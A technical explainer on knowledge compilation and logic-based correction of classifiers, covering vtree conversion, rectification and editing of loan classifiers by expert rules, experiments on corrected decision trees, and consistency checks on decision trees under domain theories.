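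This works so well because the missing variables always run to the end of the list. In other circuits, they can form many overlapping intervals in the middle, which allow less sharing. *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (2019) proves that, for some decomposable circuits of size m with n variables, every method that attaches gates in this way produces a circuit of size at least proportional to m × α(m, n). Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any circuit a computer could store, so the lower bound is barely more than linear. The paper leaves open whether a different kind of method could do better.

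Smoothing can make a circuit much larger if the result must also have only two levels of gates. The DNF (x1 ∧ ... ∧ x20) ∨ y has two terms. In a smooth DNF, every term contains all 21 variables, so the smooth version needs one term for each of the function's 1,048,577 models. A smooth d-DNNF for the same function needs only 84 connections.

### Moving to another variable order or vtree

Changing the variable order can make an OBDD much larger, as the two OBDDs for the document rules show. Any algorithm that builds the larger one must write down its two million nodes, but its running time can still be bounded in terms of the sizes of the old and new diagrams. Berkholz and Micun cite a method that turns an OBDD of size a into the smallest OBDD for the new order, of size b, in time proportional to ab × log b.

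Their own algorithm for moving a TDD to a new vtree, on which the equivalence test for TDDs relies, builds the new TDD from the leaves of the new vtree upwards. For each node of the TDD, it stores one sample assignment to the variables below that node. At an inner vtree node it works as follows:

1. Combine each sample from the left side with each sample from the right.
2. Fix the variables in the *old* TDD according to each combined sample, and reduce the result to its canonical form.
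3. If two samples leave the same function, merge them into one node and keep one of the samples.

Suppose the parity TDD must be converted to a vtree with A and C on one side and B and D on the other. In the old TDD, fixing A and C to the samples 00 or 11 leaves the condition "B and D contain an odd number of ones", and fixing them to 01 or 10 leaves "B and D contain an even number of ones". The four samples leave only two distinct conditions, so the new TDD gets two nodes for A and C instead of four.

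Because the algorithm merges nodes as it goes, it holds at most w² extra nodes at any moment, where w is the largest number of nodes at any one vtree node of the new TDD. The total time is at most proportional to the fourth power of the new TDD's size, multiplied by a polynomial in the old TDD's size.

The old circuit can also be an SDD or a structured d-DNNF, because the algorithm only fixes variables in it and compares the results, and both forms allow these operations in polynomial time. Berkholz and Micun can therefore convert either form into a TDD on any vtree, in time polynomial in the sizes of the old and new circuits. They can also test in polynomial time whether a TDD and a structured d-DNNF on different vtrees compute the same function. For some functions, the new TDD may be exponentially larger than the old circuit. The hidden weighted bit function, for example, has a small SDD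 but only exponentially large TDDs.

Their other result concerns the move from a vtree to a plain variable order, which turns a TDD into an OBDD. At each vtree node, the program already has an OBDD for each of the two sides. It puts the one for the side with more variables on top, and attaches a copy of the other to each of its possible outcomes. With at most w outcomes, the largest size M(k) for k variables satisfies

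M(k) ≤ M(k − 1) + w × M(k/2).

Only the smaller side is copied, and it has at most half of the variables, so the growth stays quasi-polynomial. For w = 4 and 64 variables, the recurrence gives at most about 3.8 million test nodes, whereas a complete decision tree would have 2^64 leaves. This bound also shows that TDDs are never exponentially smaller than the best OBDDs, a question Capelli and colleagues had left open earlier in 2026. The quasi-polynomial gap from the section on size is therefore the largest possible.

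For SDDs and structured d-DNNFs, no known method moves a circuit to a new vtree, within the same form, in time polynomial in the sizes of the old and new circuits. Even checking a given conversion may be hard. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* therefore allows only small local changes to the vtree in each proof step, which a program can verify in polynomial time. Berkholz and Micun also ask whether any structured form has a canonical form that is always the smallest for its vtree and is exponentially smaller than an OBDD for some functions.

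## How can a classifier be corrected to obey expert rules, and how large does it become?

The rules in the previous section only forbade loans, so the bank could enforce them by forming f ∧ R. Experts also have rules that require a loan. In the example that Coste-Marquis and Marquis use, a bank employee called Alice is surprised that the classifier refuses Bob, because she has already lent money to people with his profile. She has two rules:

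- An applicant with a low income and no debts gets the loan: (x1 ∧ ¬x3) ⇒ y.
- An applicant who has not repaid an earlier loan does not get it: ¬x2 ⇒ ¬y.

Let T be the conjunction of the two rules. Alice trusts T more than the classifier, which a program learned from data that may contain errors. She wants a classifier that obeys T and otherwise decides as before.

### Why conjoining the rules is not enough

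T includes the class y, so we write the classifier as f ⇔ y, a formula over the features and the class. This formula has exactly one model for each input. Conjoining it with T removes every model that breaks a rule, without adding a replacement. For Bob, f ⇔ y requires y = 0 and T requires y = 1, so (f ⇔ y) ∧ T has no model with his input. Of the eight inputs, only 010, 011 and 111 still have a class.

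Coste-Marquis and Marquis introduced a new operation, rectification, to address this failure in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021). Logicians already had a theory of belief revision, which studies how to add new information to a set of beliefs. One of its standard postulates is that if the new information is consistent with the old, the result is their conjunction. Here the conjunction has three models, so it is consistent, and every standard revision operator would return it and leave five applicants without a decision.

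The postulate makes sense for beliefs because their models are candidates for the one true state of the world, so ruling some out narrows the search. The models of a classifier are a list of decisions, and the bank needs all of them. Coste-Marquis and Marquis proved that no standard revision operator is a rectification operator.

The conjunction is still useful for measuring how well a classifier obeys the rules. Each of its models is an input on which the classifier already complies, so the loan classifier complies on three of the eight inputs. Computing the share of inputs on which a classifier complies is as hard as counting the models of an arbitrary formula, even if every clause of the rules has two variables and no negation. The computation takes polynomial time if the classifier and the rules are OBDDs with the same order, or structured d-DNNFs with the same vtree. When the share is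 low, Coste-Marquis and Marquis suggest cleaning the training data and learning the classifier again.

### The six postulates

Their definition covers classifiers with several yes/no labels, such as "grant the loan" and "ask for a guarantor". The rules *fix* a label for an input if they allow some combination of labels there and all the allowed combinations agree on that label. If the rules contradict each other on an input, they allow no combination and fix nothing. A rectification operator takes a classifier and a set of rules and returns a new classifier, subject to six postulates:

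1. The result is still a classifier, with exactly one value of every label for each input.
2. If the old labels of an input agree with everything the rules fix there, they stay as they are.
3. For every input, the new labels agree with everything the rules fix.
4. If the rules have no model at all, the classifier does not change.
5. Only the meaning of the classifier and the rules matters, not how someone wrote them down.
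6. Variables other than features and labels, such as names for the gates of a circuit, have no influence on the result.

With a single label, these postulates leave exactly one possible result. For each input, the rules either require class 1, require class 0, allow both or allow neither. The input keeps its old class if the rules allow both or neither, or if they require the class it already has. Otherwise the rules require the other class, and since there are only two, the input must change to that one.

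When a classifier has several labels, there can be more than one valid correction. Suppose it refuses an applicant a loan and asks for no guarantor, while the rules require the loan and leave the guarantor open. Granting the loan with or without a guarantor satisfies all six postulates. If the rules fix k of m labels and the old classifier has at least one of those k wrong, 2^(m − k) combinations are possible for that input. One operator in the 2021 paper changes only the wrong labels. Others select from the combinations the rules allow by a preference, such as for the combination the classifier gives most often.

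The postulates also don't guarantee that a corrected classifier obeys every rule when there are several labels. For example, a rule that requires a guarantor or collateral fixes neither label. A classifier that asks for neither therefore passes the test in the second postulate and has to stay unchanged, although it breaks the rule. Coste-Marquis and Marquis considered a stricter third postulate that would require full obedience, but it contradicts the second. They kept the weaker version and mention another family of operators that enforces such rules by relaxing the second postulate. This problem doesn't arise with one label, because rules that exclude one of two classes fix the other.

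### The formula for one label

In 2023, Coste-Marquis and Marquis turned the argument about the four cases into a formula. An input satisfies T | y if the rules allow class 1 for it, and T | ¬y if they allow class 0. Let

P = (T | y) ∧ ¬(T | ¬y)

N = (T | ¬y) ∧ ¬(T | y)

P is true for inputs that must be positive, and N for inputs that must be negative. The new classifier is

(f ∧ ¬N) ∨ P.

It keeps the old positive inputs except those in N, and adds those in P.

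For Alice's rules, setting y to 1 satisfies the rule about low incomes and reduces the other to x2. Setting y to 0 satisfies the rule about repaid loans and leaves ¬x1 ∨ x3. Therefore

P = x2 ∧ ¬(¬x1 ∨ x3) = x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3

N = (¬x1 ∨ x3) ∧ ¬x2.

Bob's input, 110, is the only one in P, and the inputs in N are 000, 001 and 101. The old classifier accepted 000, 001, 101 and 111, so removing N leaves 111, and adding P gives 110 and 111. The corrected classifier is x1 ∧ x2.

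| Input | Old class | Class required by the rules | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | either | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | either | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | contradiction | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | either | 1 |

The new classifier obeys Alice's rules wherever they are consistent, but it is still a poor lending policy because it grants loans only to people with low incomes. Under the old classifier, a higher income could turn an approval into a refusal only for people who had repaid an earlier loan and had debts. Now it does so for everyone who has repaid a loan. Neither rule covers people with higher incomes who have repaid a loan, so the second postulate preserves the old refusals. Alice would have to notice this and add a third rule, (¬x1 ∧ x2) ⇒ y. Rectifying f by all three rules gives the classifier x2, which grants the loan to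 exactly those who have repaid an earlier one.

### When the rules conflict

For input 100, an applicant with a low income, no repaid loan and no debts, one of Alice's rules requires the loan and the other forbids it. Neither P nor N contains this input, so the applicant keeps the old class, which is a refusal. Whenever the rules conflict, the old classifier's decision stands, whether it grants or refuses the loan, even though Alice trusts that classifier less than either rule.

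A bank can look for conflicts between the rules before it corrects the classifier. These conflicts are the models of ¬(T | y) ∧ ¬(T | ¬y), so finding one is a consistency check. In this example, the formula is ¬x2 ∧ x1 ∧ ¬x3, whose only model is 100. Alice can then decide which rule should have an exception.

Skipping this check is riskier if a program applies the rules one at a time. The formula for a single rule is simpler. The new classifier is f ∨ φ for a rule φ ⇒ y, and f ∧ ¬φ for a rule φ ⇒ ¬y. If the program applies the rule about low incomes and then the one about repaid loans, the result is x1 ∧ x2, as before. In the opposite order, the result is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬x3), which grants the loan on input 100. The order matters only when rules conflict, because the last rule applied then overrides the earlier ones.

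### How large is the corrected circuit?

The formula for the 2021 operators is impractical because it lists every input with its new labels, which takes 2^n terms for n features, or over a billion for thirty. The 2023 formula uses f once and T twice, with y fixed to 1 in one copy of T and to 0 in the other. The new circuit therefore has roughly |f| + 2|T| connections, where |f| and |T| are the sizes of the old circuits. Building the circuit and using it to classify an applicant both take linear time.

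However, a circuit of linear size doesn't always allow a fast consistency check. If a classifier refuses everyone and the only rule is C ⇒ y, where C is any CNF, the formula gives P = C and N = 0, so the new classifier is C. Checking whether it ever grants a loan then means solving SAT, even though the old classifier was a constant. Starting from two decomposable circuits doesn't solve the problem, because the formula negates parts of T and conjoins them with parts that contain the same variables.

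To keep the fast check, the bank needs a form in which negation, conjunction and disjunction all take polynomial time. Decision trees, OBDDs with a common order and SDDs with a common vtree all qualify. For OBDDs, a program can traverse f, T | y and T | ¬y in parallel. If f has a nodes and T has t, there are at most a × t² combinations of nodes, which bounds the size of the result.

P and N are never true together, so under the formula, inputs at a 1-leaf of the old decision tree keep class 1 unless N is true, and inputs at a 0-leaf get class 1 only if P is true. The program therefore replaces each 1-leaf with a tree for ¬N and each 0-leaf with a tree for P. If the trees for f, T | y and T | ¬y have a, b and c leaves, the new tree has at most a × b × c leaves.

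In the loan example this limit is 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 leaves, but the new tree has only three after the clean-up. Below x1 = 0, every leaf becomes a refusal, so the clean-up removes the test of x2. Below x1 = 1, both outcomes of the test of x3 lead to the same test of x2, so the clean-up removes the test of x3. The new tree tests x1 and then x2, and has one leaf fewer than the old tree.

The polynomial bound for trees assumes that the rules are already written as a tree, which may be huge. The twenty document rules from the previous section are short clauses, but their smallest tree has over two million leaves. Using those rules to rectify the one-leaf tree that approves everyone must produce a tree of that size. Coste-Marquis and Marquis note that a single clause or term doesn't cause this problem, because a program can turn it into a tree in linear time.

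### Forests and several labels

A random forest obeys the rules if each of its trees does. After the program rectifies every tree, each one votes for the required class wherever the rules fix one and votes as before on other inputs. The total size again grows only polynomially if the rules form a small tree.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis state the same for boosted trees. One way to see why is to add a regression tree to the ensemble that outputs a very large positive number on the inputs in P, a very large negative number on those in N, and 0 everywhere else. If these numbers are larger in magnitude than any total the other trees can produce, the new tree determines the decision wherever the rules do, and the original trees need no changes. The PyXAI library implements rectification for decision trees and random forests with two classes. Its documentation lists boosted trees and problems with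 more classes as under development.

With several labels, finding the new labels of even one input can be hard. Coste-Marquis and Marquis proved that this is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every rectification operator if the rules are a CNF, even when the classifier's size is bounded by a constant. After the program fixes the features, a CNF over several labels can still contain many undecided variables, and consistency checks are needed to find which labels it fixes. With a single label y and no auxiliary variables, only y remains undecided.

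Compiling the rules into a DNNF lets the bank correct the classifier's output without building the rectified circuit. For each applicant, the program fixes the features in the DNNF and runs two linear-time checks per label, one for whether the rules still allow 0 and one for whether they still allow 1. It then corrects only the labels that break the rules. The bank can keep its classifier and the compiled rules as separate files, but it then has no single circuit on which to check the corrected classifier as a whole.

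### What a single rule does to a tree

In a decision tree, a rule such as "conditions φ, therefore refuse" affects only the 1-leaves whose paths are compatible with φ. The program replaces each of these leaves with a chain of tests for the conditions in φ that the path has not tested yet. An applicant who meets all of them reaches a 0-leaf, and anyone else still reaches a 1-leaf. If the path lacks d conditions, the chain adds d tests and d leaves. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* that a forest of size |F| grows to a size at most proportional to |F| × |R|, where |R| is the length of the rule.

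The clean-up can more than undo this growth. PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* gives two examples with the number of nodes after each stage:

| Stage | Small loan tree | Tree for the compas data |
|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 11 | 1,079 |
| After attaching the rule | 17 | 3,559 |
| After removing impossible branches | 11 | 1,079 |
| After removing redundant tests | 7 | 619 |

The small tree uses income, earlier repayment and whether the applicant has a permanent job. The rule refuses everyone with an income of at most 30 (in thousands of dollars), so a later test of whether the income exceeds 20 is unnecessary. The compas data describe criminal defendants, and the class is whether they reoffended within two years. The rule for this dataset has four conditions, and its tree has nine nodes. Attaching it adds 2,480 nodes, which matches eight extra nodes at each of 310 leaves. In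 both examples, all the extra nodes are on impossible branches. Each rule also makes all the leaves of some subtrees give the same class, so the final trees are smaller than the originals.

A rule can simplify a tree if it is broad enough to replace many small distinctions. A narrow rule normally makes the tree grow, because it adds an exception in a few regions and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Editing: learning from examples instead of rules

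Rectification never generalises beyond the rules. If Alice writes a rule that fits only Bob's exact profile, the decision changes only for that profile, even if she meant Bob as an example of a wider group.

Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, studied operations that can generalise. A *positive edit* takes a classifier and a set of inputs that should be positive. It has to satisfy four postulates:

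- The new classifier accepts all the examples.
- If the old classifier already accepted them all, nothing changes.
- The way someone wrote the classifier and the examples doesn't matter.
- If the edited classifier also accepts some further inputs, adding them to the examples would have given the same result.

Unlike rectification, editing may change the class of inputs that are not among the examples. The postulates even allow an operator that accepts every possible applicant as soon as one example is misclassified.

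The paper uses a version of the loan story with four features: a high income (p), owning one's home (q), having no debts (r) and having repaid an earlier loan (s). The old classifier, p ∧ q ∧ r, accepts two of the sixteen inputs. Alice wants to accept Bob, who is 0011 in this encoding, and two other customers, Cindy and Dan, who both have the profile 0101. Three of the operators give very different results:

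| Operator | New classifier | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: add only the examples | (p ∧ q ∧ r) ∨ 0011 ∨ 0101 | 4 |
| Generalise between each example and the closest accepted inputs | s ∧ (q ∨ r) | 6 |
| Dilation: accept everything within the necessary distance | p ∨ q ∨ r | 14 |

The basic operator gives the same result as rectifying by the rule "these profiles get the loan". The generalising operator finds the accepted input closest to each example, here 1111 for both, and keeps the features they share, r ∧ s for Bob and q ∧ s for the others. The new classifier is plausible, but it rejects 1110, an applicant with a high income, a home and no debts whom the old classifier accepted. Dilation accepts every input that differs from an old positive one in at most two features, because each example differs from its closest accepted input in two. It rejects only applicants with debts,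 a low income and no home.

A second edit can also undo the first. Suppose Alice, after the dilation, wants to refuse Emir, whose profile is 0100. The operator for negative examples shrinks the accepted set until it excludes him. The set then consists of everyone with at least two of p, q and r, which excludes Bob, Cindy and Dan again. Schwind and colleagues therefore give separate postulates for edits that use positive and negative examples at once. Two rectifications, by contrast, can undo each other only if their rules conflict.

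Editing suits a bank whose examples represent wider groups and which will check what else has changed. An auditor who must certify that a specific rule holds and that all other decisions are unchanged needs rectification. Both operations require a complete formula for the classifier. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) drops this requirement by revising a set of rules that only approximates the classifier and may be incomplete or contradictory.

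### Correcting a tree towards a boosted tree

The expert need not be human. In their 2026 experiments, Audemard and colleagues used a boosted tree as the source of rules and corrected a single decision tree until it made the same decisions on the available data. Translating the boosted tree exactly could take exponential space, so their program corrects the decision tree only when the two classifiers disagree on an input that actually occurs:

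1. Find a set of the input's properties that is enough to guarantee the boosted tree's decision.
2. Turn these properties into a rule with that decision as its conclusion.
3. Rectify the decision tree by the rule and clean it up.

In the example, the boosted tree grants a loan only to applicants who earn over 30 and have a permanent job. The decision tree also accepts an applicant who earns between 20 and 30, has repaid a loan and has a permanent job. The boosted tree refuses anyone who earns at most 30, so the new rule does the same. This corrects the decision tree's answer for that applicant and for another with the same salary and job who has not repaid a loan. The two trees still disagree about an applicant with a higher salary and no permanent job until such a person applies.

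The boosted tree obeys every rule that the program extracts from it, so the rules never conflict, and a correction never creates a new disagreement with the boosted tree. Broader rules remove more of the existing disagreements. The broadest rules come from sufficient reasons, which are hard to compute for boosted trees. The program instead uses explanations that it can find in polynomial time but that may contain unnecessary conditions.

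The researchers tested the method on 13 datasets. For each, they trained a boosted tree and ten decision trees on 70% of the records. They used the other 30% both to trigger corrections and to measure agreement between the boosted tree and the decision trees. They compared rectification with retraining, the more common way to correct a model. After each disagreement, the retraining program added as many as 100 artificial inputs that matched the explanation, removed training records that contradicted it, and learned a new tree.

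The table gives median results for six of the datasets, with no limit on tree depth. Rectification always ended with 100% agreement on the test data.

| Dataset | Agreement at start | Corrections | Nodes at start | Nodes after rectification | Agreement after retraining | Nodes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biodegradation | 85.0% | 47 | 183 | 76,331 | 90.9% | 339 |
| bank | 88.8% | 153 | 512 | 12,273 | 94.2% | 941 |
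| contraceptive | 71.5% | 113 | 676 | 4,543 | 94.6% | 559 |
| australian | 84.5% | 30 | 118 | 2,527 | 97.1% | 221 |
| balance (0 vs 1) | 90.7% | 18 | 164 | 201 | 94.1% | 163 |
| compas | 86.3% | 71 | 1,022 | 465 | 99.6% | 341 |

The tree for biodegradation became 417 times larger, while the tree for compas lost more than half its nodes. Compas was the only one of the 13 datasets on which the unrestricted tree shrank. Its 71 corrections resolved about 254 disagreements, so each rule covered several test inputs on average. On biodegradation, 47 corrections resolved about 48 disagreements, so nearly every rule fixed a single test input. The rules probably covered fewer inputs on biodegradation because its boosted tree distinguishes 242 yes/no conditions, which allows much narrower rules than the 33 conditions for compas.

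The tree for biodegradation grew fastest at the beginning. The first correction took it from 183 nodes to 326, and the second took it to 571. Growth averaged about 14% per correction over all 47, which is far below the worst case for repeated corrections but still compounds. Starting with a smaller tree made little difference. An initial tree with limited depth had 30 nodes and grew to 57,826 after rectification.

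Retraining kept the trees small but never reached full agreement on any dataset, because learning a new tree can bring back an error that an earlier step had corrected. With limited depth, it sometimes reduced agreement, which fell from 86.8% to 76.3% on biodegradation. Retraining on this dataset also took 367 seconds, compared with 8 for all the rectification steps with unrestricted trees.

Retraining may be a better choice than rectification for a user who can accept a few disagreements. On compas, the first retraining step raised agreement from 86.3% to 99.6% with a tree of 314 nodes, while the first rectification raised it to 87.9%.

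The large trees were still quick to explain. When Audemard and colleagues ran the test of sufficient reasons described earlier on the corrected trees, no computation reached the time limit, and the average stayed below 0.7 seconds on every dataset. With the boosted trees, 20 inputs timed out on the biodegradation data and 19 on the breast-tumor data, in addition to the timeouts on the bank and contraceptive data mentioned earlier. The biodegradation computations that finished took 88 seconds on average, compared with 0.55 seconds on the corrected tree, even though that tree had 76,000 nodes.

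These times compare explanations of two different classifiers. The experiment measured the 100% agreement only on the test data (about 316 inputs for biodegradation), which was also the source of the corrections, so it did not measure agreement on new inputs. A sufficient reason computed from the corrected tree is valid for every input to that tree, but the boosted tree may decide differently on some of them. A bank relying on such explanations should therefore also use the corrected tree for its decisions. The limited agreement also keeps the trees manageable. The exact tree for a small compas forest in the earlier section had 7.8 million nodes, compared with 465 here.

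Agreement with the boosted tree is also useful only to the extent that the boosted tree is accurate. On the biodegradation data, the boosted tree was right 84.7% of the time and the initial decision trees 81.1%, so the much larger tree gained less than four percentage points of accuracy. On the breast-tumor data, the boosted tree was right on only 53.5% of the test inputs, so a tree that copies it perfectly has the same low accuracy.

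A user can stop after any correction if the benefit no longer justifies the tree's size. Audemard and colleagues also suggest minimising the tree between corrections, but finding the smallest equivalent decision tree is NP-hard, and so is finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size.

### Rules taken from the training data

In 2025, Audemard and colleagues again ran experiments on 13 datasets, some of them different, but took the rules from the training records. A data-mining program searched for short rules that held without exception in those records, and dropped any rule that conflicted with one it had already kept. The researchers then rectified decision trees and forests of 100 trees by up to 100 of these rules. The table shows the average number of nodes before and after.

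| Dataset | Tree before | Tree after | Forest before | Forest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biodegradation | 189 | 97,609 | 12,612 | 398,475 |
| australian | 141 | 5,325 | 11,104 | 18,725 |
| cnae | 54 | 3,531 | 2,100 | 39,332 |
| contraceptive | 449 | 689 | 18,480 | 39,697 |
| compas | 772 | 810 | 77,957 | 81,260 |

Size again grew most on biodegradation and hardly at all on compas, although the rules came from a different source. The final size therefore seems to depend more on the data and the conditions in the trees than on the number of rules.

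A rule without exceptions in a few hundred records may still be false, so these rules deserve less trust than Alice's. They still improved predictions on most datasets, usually slightly. On biodegradation, the F-score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds, rose from 0.62 to 0.69 for the trees and from 0.77 to 0.78 for the forests. Explaining a decision of the enlarged forest took about 1.06 seconds on average, up from 0.09. The program looked for explanations that guarantee the votes of a majority of the trees, rather than for sufficient reasons.

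## Are checks on a decision tree still fast when some inputs are impossible?

To find out whether a decision tree ever grants a loan, a program only has to look for a leaf of class 1, provided that some input reaches every leaf. This condition can fail when features depend on each other. Suppose a bank has a tree that grants a loan to everyone with an income above 30 (in thousands of dollars), and to others if they have repaid an earlier loan. The bank then attaches a rule that refuses anyone whose income is not above 20. With a for "income above 30", b for "income above 20" and r for "has repaid an earlier loan", the new tree has five leaves:

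| Path | Class |
|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 |
| a = 0, r = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, r = 1, b = 0 | 0 |
| a = 0, r = 0 | 0 |

Nobody can reach the second leaf, because an income above 30 is also above 20. But the tree's formula, b ∧ (a ∨ r), doesn't include this relation between a and b, so a check on the tree alone wrongly reports that the bank can refuse someone who earns more than 30. The program needs the domain theory a ⇒ b to avoid this error.

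In general, the check takes a tree, a domain theory Σ and a class, and determines whether any input that satisfies Σ reaches a leaf of that class. An auditor can also fix some features first, for example a = 1. The clean-up of corrected trees would delete the impossible leaf, but the program would still need Σ to answer questions about partial inputs. For example, another tree for the same policy tests r first, then b if r = 1 and a if r = 0. Applicants can reach all four of its leaves, including the refusal for r = 1 and b = 0. Once a is fixed to 1, no applicant can reach that refusal, but the tree alone doesn't show this.

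### Why an arbitrary theory makes the check hard

The check is in NP, because a program can quickly verify that a given input satisfies Σ and reaches the right class. It is also NP-complete, even for a tree with a single leaf. Every input reaches that leaf, so if its class is 1, the check amounts to deciding whether Σ is consistent, which is SAT when Σ can be any CNF.

A bank with real customers knows that its domain theory is consistent, but that doesn't make the check easy. Take any CNF C and add the literal ¬t to every clause, where t is a new feature. Every input with t = 0 satisfies the resulting theory, so possible inputs are easy to find. If a tree tests only t and gives class 1 when t = 1, a possible input of class 1 exists exactly when C is consistent. The check is therefore NP-complete even for a tree with one test.

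Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for explanations in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*. With a CNF theory, finding a sufficient reason for a decision is NP-hard even if the tree has only one test and the program starts from a possible input.

### One consistency check per leaf

The check becomes fast if a program can fix some features in the theory and quickly test what remains for consistency. It then works through the leaves of the given class:

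1. Collect the feature values on the path to the leaf, together with any values the auditor has fixed. If they contradict each other, go to the next leaf.
2. Fix these values in Σ and check whether the result is consistent.
3. If it is, stop. A satisfying assignment for the remaining features completes a possible input that reaches the leaf.
4. If no leaf passes, no possible input gets the class.

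This works because every input in the class reaches exactly one of these leaves. The possible inputs that reach a leaf are the models of Σ that agree with its path, so the program can examine each leaf separately, without having to merge the tree with the theory.

If the tree has L leaves and n features, and the theory has size |Σ| and can be checked in linear time, the total time is at most proportional to L × (n + |Σ|). For 1,000 leaves, 50 features and a theory with 10,000 literals, this is about 10 million steps.

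Merging can take far more work than the path-by-path check. If the domain theory is the twenty document rules from an earlier section, merging them with a one-leaf tree produces over two million leaves, while the path-by-path check reads the twenty clauses once.

If the theory is a d-DNNF, the program can also count the possible inputs that reach each leaf and add up the counts. The income example has six possible inputs. Two reach the leaf for a = b = 1 and one reaches the other leaf of class 1, so the bank grants a loan for three of the six.

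### Which theories allow this

Several common kinds of domain theory qualify:

| Theory | Example | Check after fixing a path |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric thresholds | Income above 30 ⇒ income above 20 | Compare the highest lower limit with the lowest upper limit |
| Two-literal clauses | The applicant has document x or document y | Follow chains of implications |
| Horn clauses | Rectangle ∧ rhombus ⇒ square | Unit propagation |
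| DNNF | Any compiled theory | Mark the gates from the bottom up |

All four checks take time linear in the size of the theory. For numeric thresholds, the path a = 1, b = 0 requires an income above 30 and at most 20, which is an empty interval. Encoding k thresholds on one number as clauses takes only k − 1 implications, each linking a threshold to the next lower one.

A two-literal clause x ∨ y means that if either literal is false, the other must be true. A set of such clauses is inconsistent exactly when a chain of these implications leads from some literal to its negation and another leads back.

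A Horn clause has at most one literal that is not negated. Unit propagation fixes every value that a clause forces and stops if two forced values conflict. If none conflict, setting all remaining features to 0 satisfies the theory, because every remaining clause contains a negated feature. In the geometry example, a path with rectangle = 1, rhombus = 1 and square = 0 fails because the rule forces "square" to be 1.

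Categories such as colours need a two-literal clause for each pair of values, to rule out both holding at once. If the list of values is complete, as for a traffic light, the theory also needs the clause "red or yellow or green", which has three literals and isn't Horn. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues point out that this theory is still easy, because its clauses are exactly its prime implicates.

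Horn clauses and two-literal clauses are easy separately, but a theory that mixes them can be as hard as any CNF. Given any CNF, we can add a feature x' for each feature x, with the clauses x ∨ x' and ¬x ∨ ¬x', which make x' the opposite of x. Replacing every unnegated x in the original clauses with ¬x' then turns them all into Horn clauses. A threshold implication ¬a ∨ b doesn't cause this problem, because it has two literals and only one is unnegated, so it fits into a theory of either kind.

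If a theory isn't one of the easy kinds, the bank can compile it into a DNNF and reuse the result each time it retrains its tree. The DNNF may be exponentially large, so it's worth checking first whether compilation is necessary. For example, every DNNF for the expander formulas is exponentially large, but these formulas don't need to be compiled because they consist of two-literal clauses.

The bank can also leave out a constraint that makes the theory hard. This can only add possible inputs, so if the check finds nobody in the refused class, the guarantee still holds for the full theory. If it finds someone, that applicant may be impossible. Adding a false constraint is more dangerous, because the check may then miss a real applicant. Constraints mined from training data carry this risk.

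### Why the method fails for random forests

In a random forest, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and these leaves together determine its class. For any choice of leaves, a program can collect the values on the paths to those leaves and check them against the theory. But 100 trees with 50 leaves each allow 50^100 choices, or about 10^170.

Checking each tree separately doesn't help. Suppose one tree votes for the loan only when r is 1, another votes for it only when r is 0, and a third always votes against it. Two of the three trees have a reachable leaf in favour of the loan, but no applicant gets both votes.

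The check on a forest is NP-complete even if all inputs are possible, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. Many forests used in practice can still be checked in reasonable time. Marques-Silva notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) that SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, and cites work in which exact explanations for random forests took less time than heuristic ones. The timeouts on boosted trees described earlier show that this success doesn't extend to every ensemble.

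### Trees that test several features at once

A node of a multivariate decision tree can test a condition on several features, such as "income above 30 or repaid an earlier loan". Such a tree can be exponentially smaller than an ordinary one. For example, a single node can test the parity of n features, while an ordinary tree needs 2^n leaves to do so.

However, when a node can test several features at once, the check can be hard even without a domain theory. A tree can test the clauses of a CNF formula one after another, sending an input to a leaf of class 1 if it fails a clause and to a single leaf of class 0 if it satisfies them all. Checking whether any input can reach the class 0 leaf then amounts to solving SAT, and a tree with m tests and m + 1 leaves can encode any SAT problem with m clauses. Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2023) use this construction in *Tractable Explaining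 of Multivariate Decision Trees* to prove that explaining such trees is NP-hard in general.

Each path through the tree imposes a list of conditions, and a test is negated wherever the path takes its "no" branch. The path-by-path method is still fast if a program can quickly check the consistency of any combination of the tests, their negations and fixed feature values. Tests that are single Horn clauses meet this requirement, because negating a clause gives an AND of literals, which is also Horn.

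A test that combines several Horn clauses may not qualify. The negation of (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬s ∨ t), for example, implies p ∨ s, which isn't Horn. Carbonnel and colleagues identify every finite set of yes/no tests that keeps the problem polynomial, assuming that the set also contains the negation of each test. All the tests must belong to the same one of these families:

- parity conditions
- conditions that both they and their negations can express as an AND of two-literal clauses, such as any condition on two features or "at least two of these three"
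- ANDs of Horn clauses in which, for any two clauses, the negated features of one include those of the other
- the same family with every literal negated

If there is a domain theory, checks stay fast only if it combines easily with the tests. Horn tests work with a Horn theory, and tests on two features work with a theory of two-literal clauses. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to features with three or more ordered values. When the literals are thresholds, parity tests on three or more of them make the problem NP-hard, but it stays polynomial for the other three families of tests.

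Oblique trees test weighted sums, such as whether income minus twice the debt exceeds 10. If all features are real numbers, each path is a system of linear inequalities, and linear programming can check whether it has a solution in polynomial time. With yes/no features, x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1 expresses the clause x ∨ y ∨ ¬z, so oblique trees can contain the hard chain of clauses. If the features are whole numbers, the check still takes polynomial time when each inequality limits only a sum or difference of two features. The constraint that years of employment can't exceed age has this form, so it can be the domain theory for such a tree.

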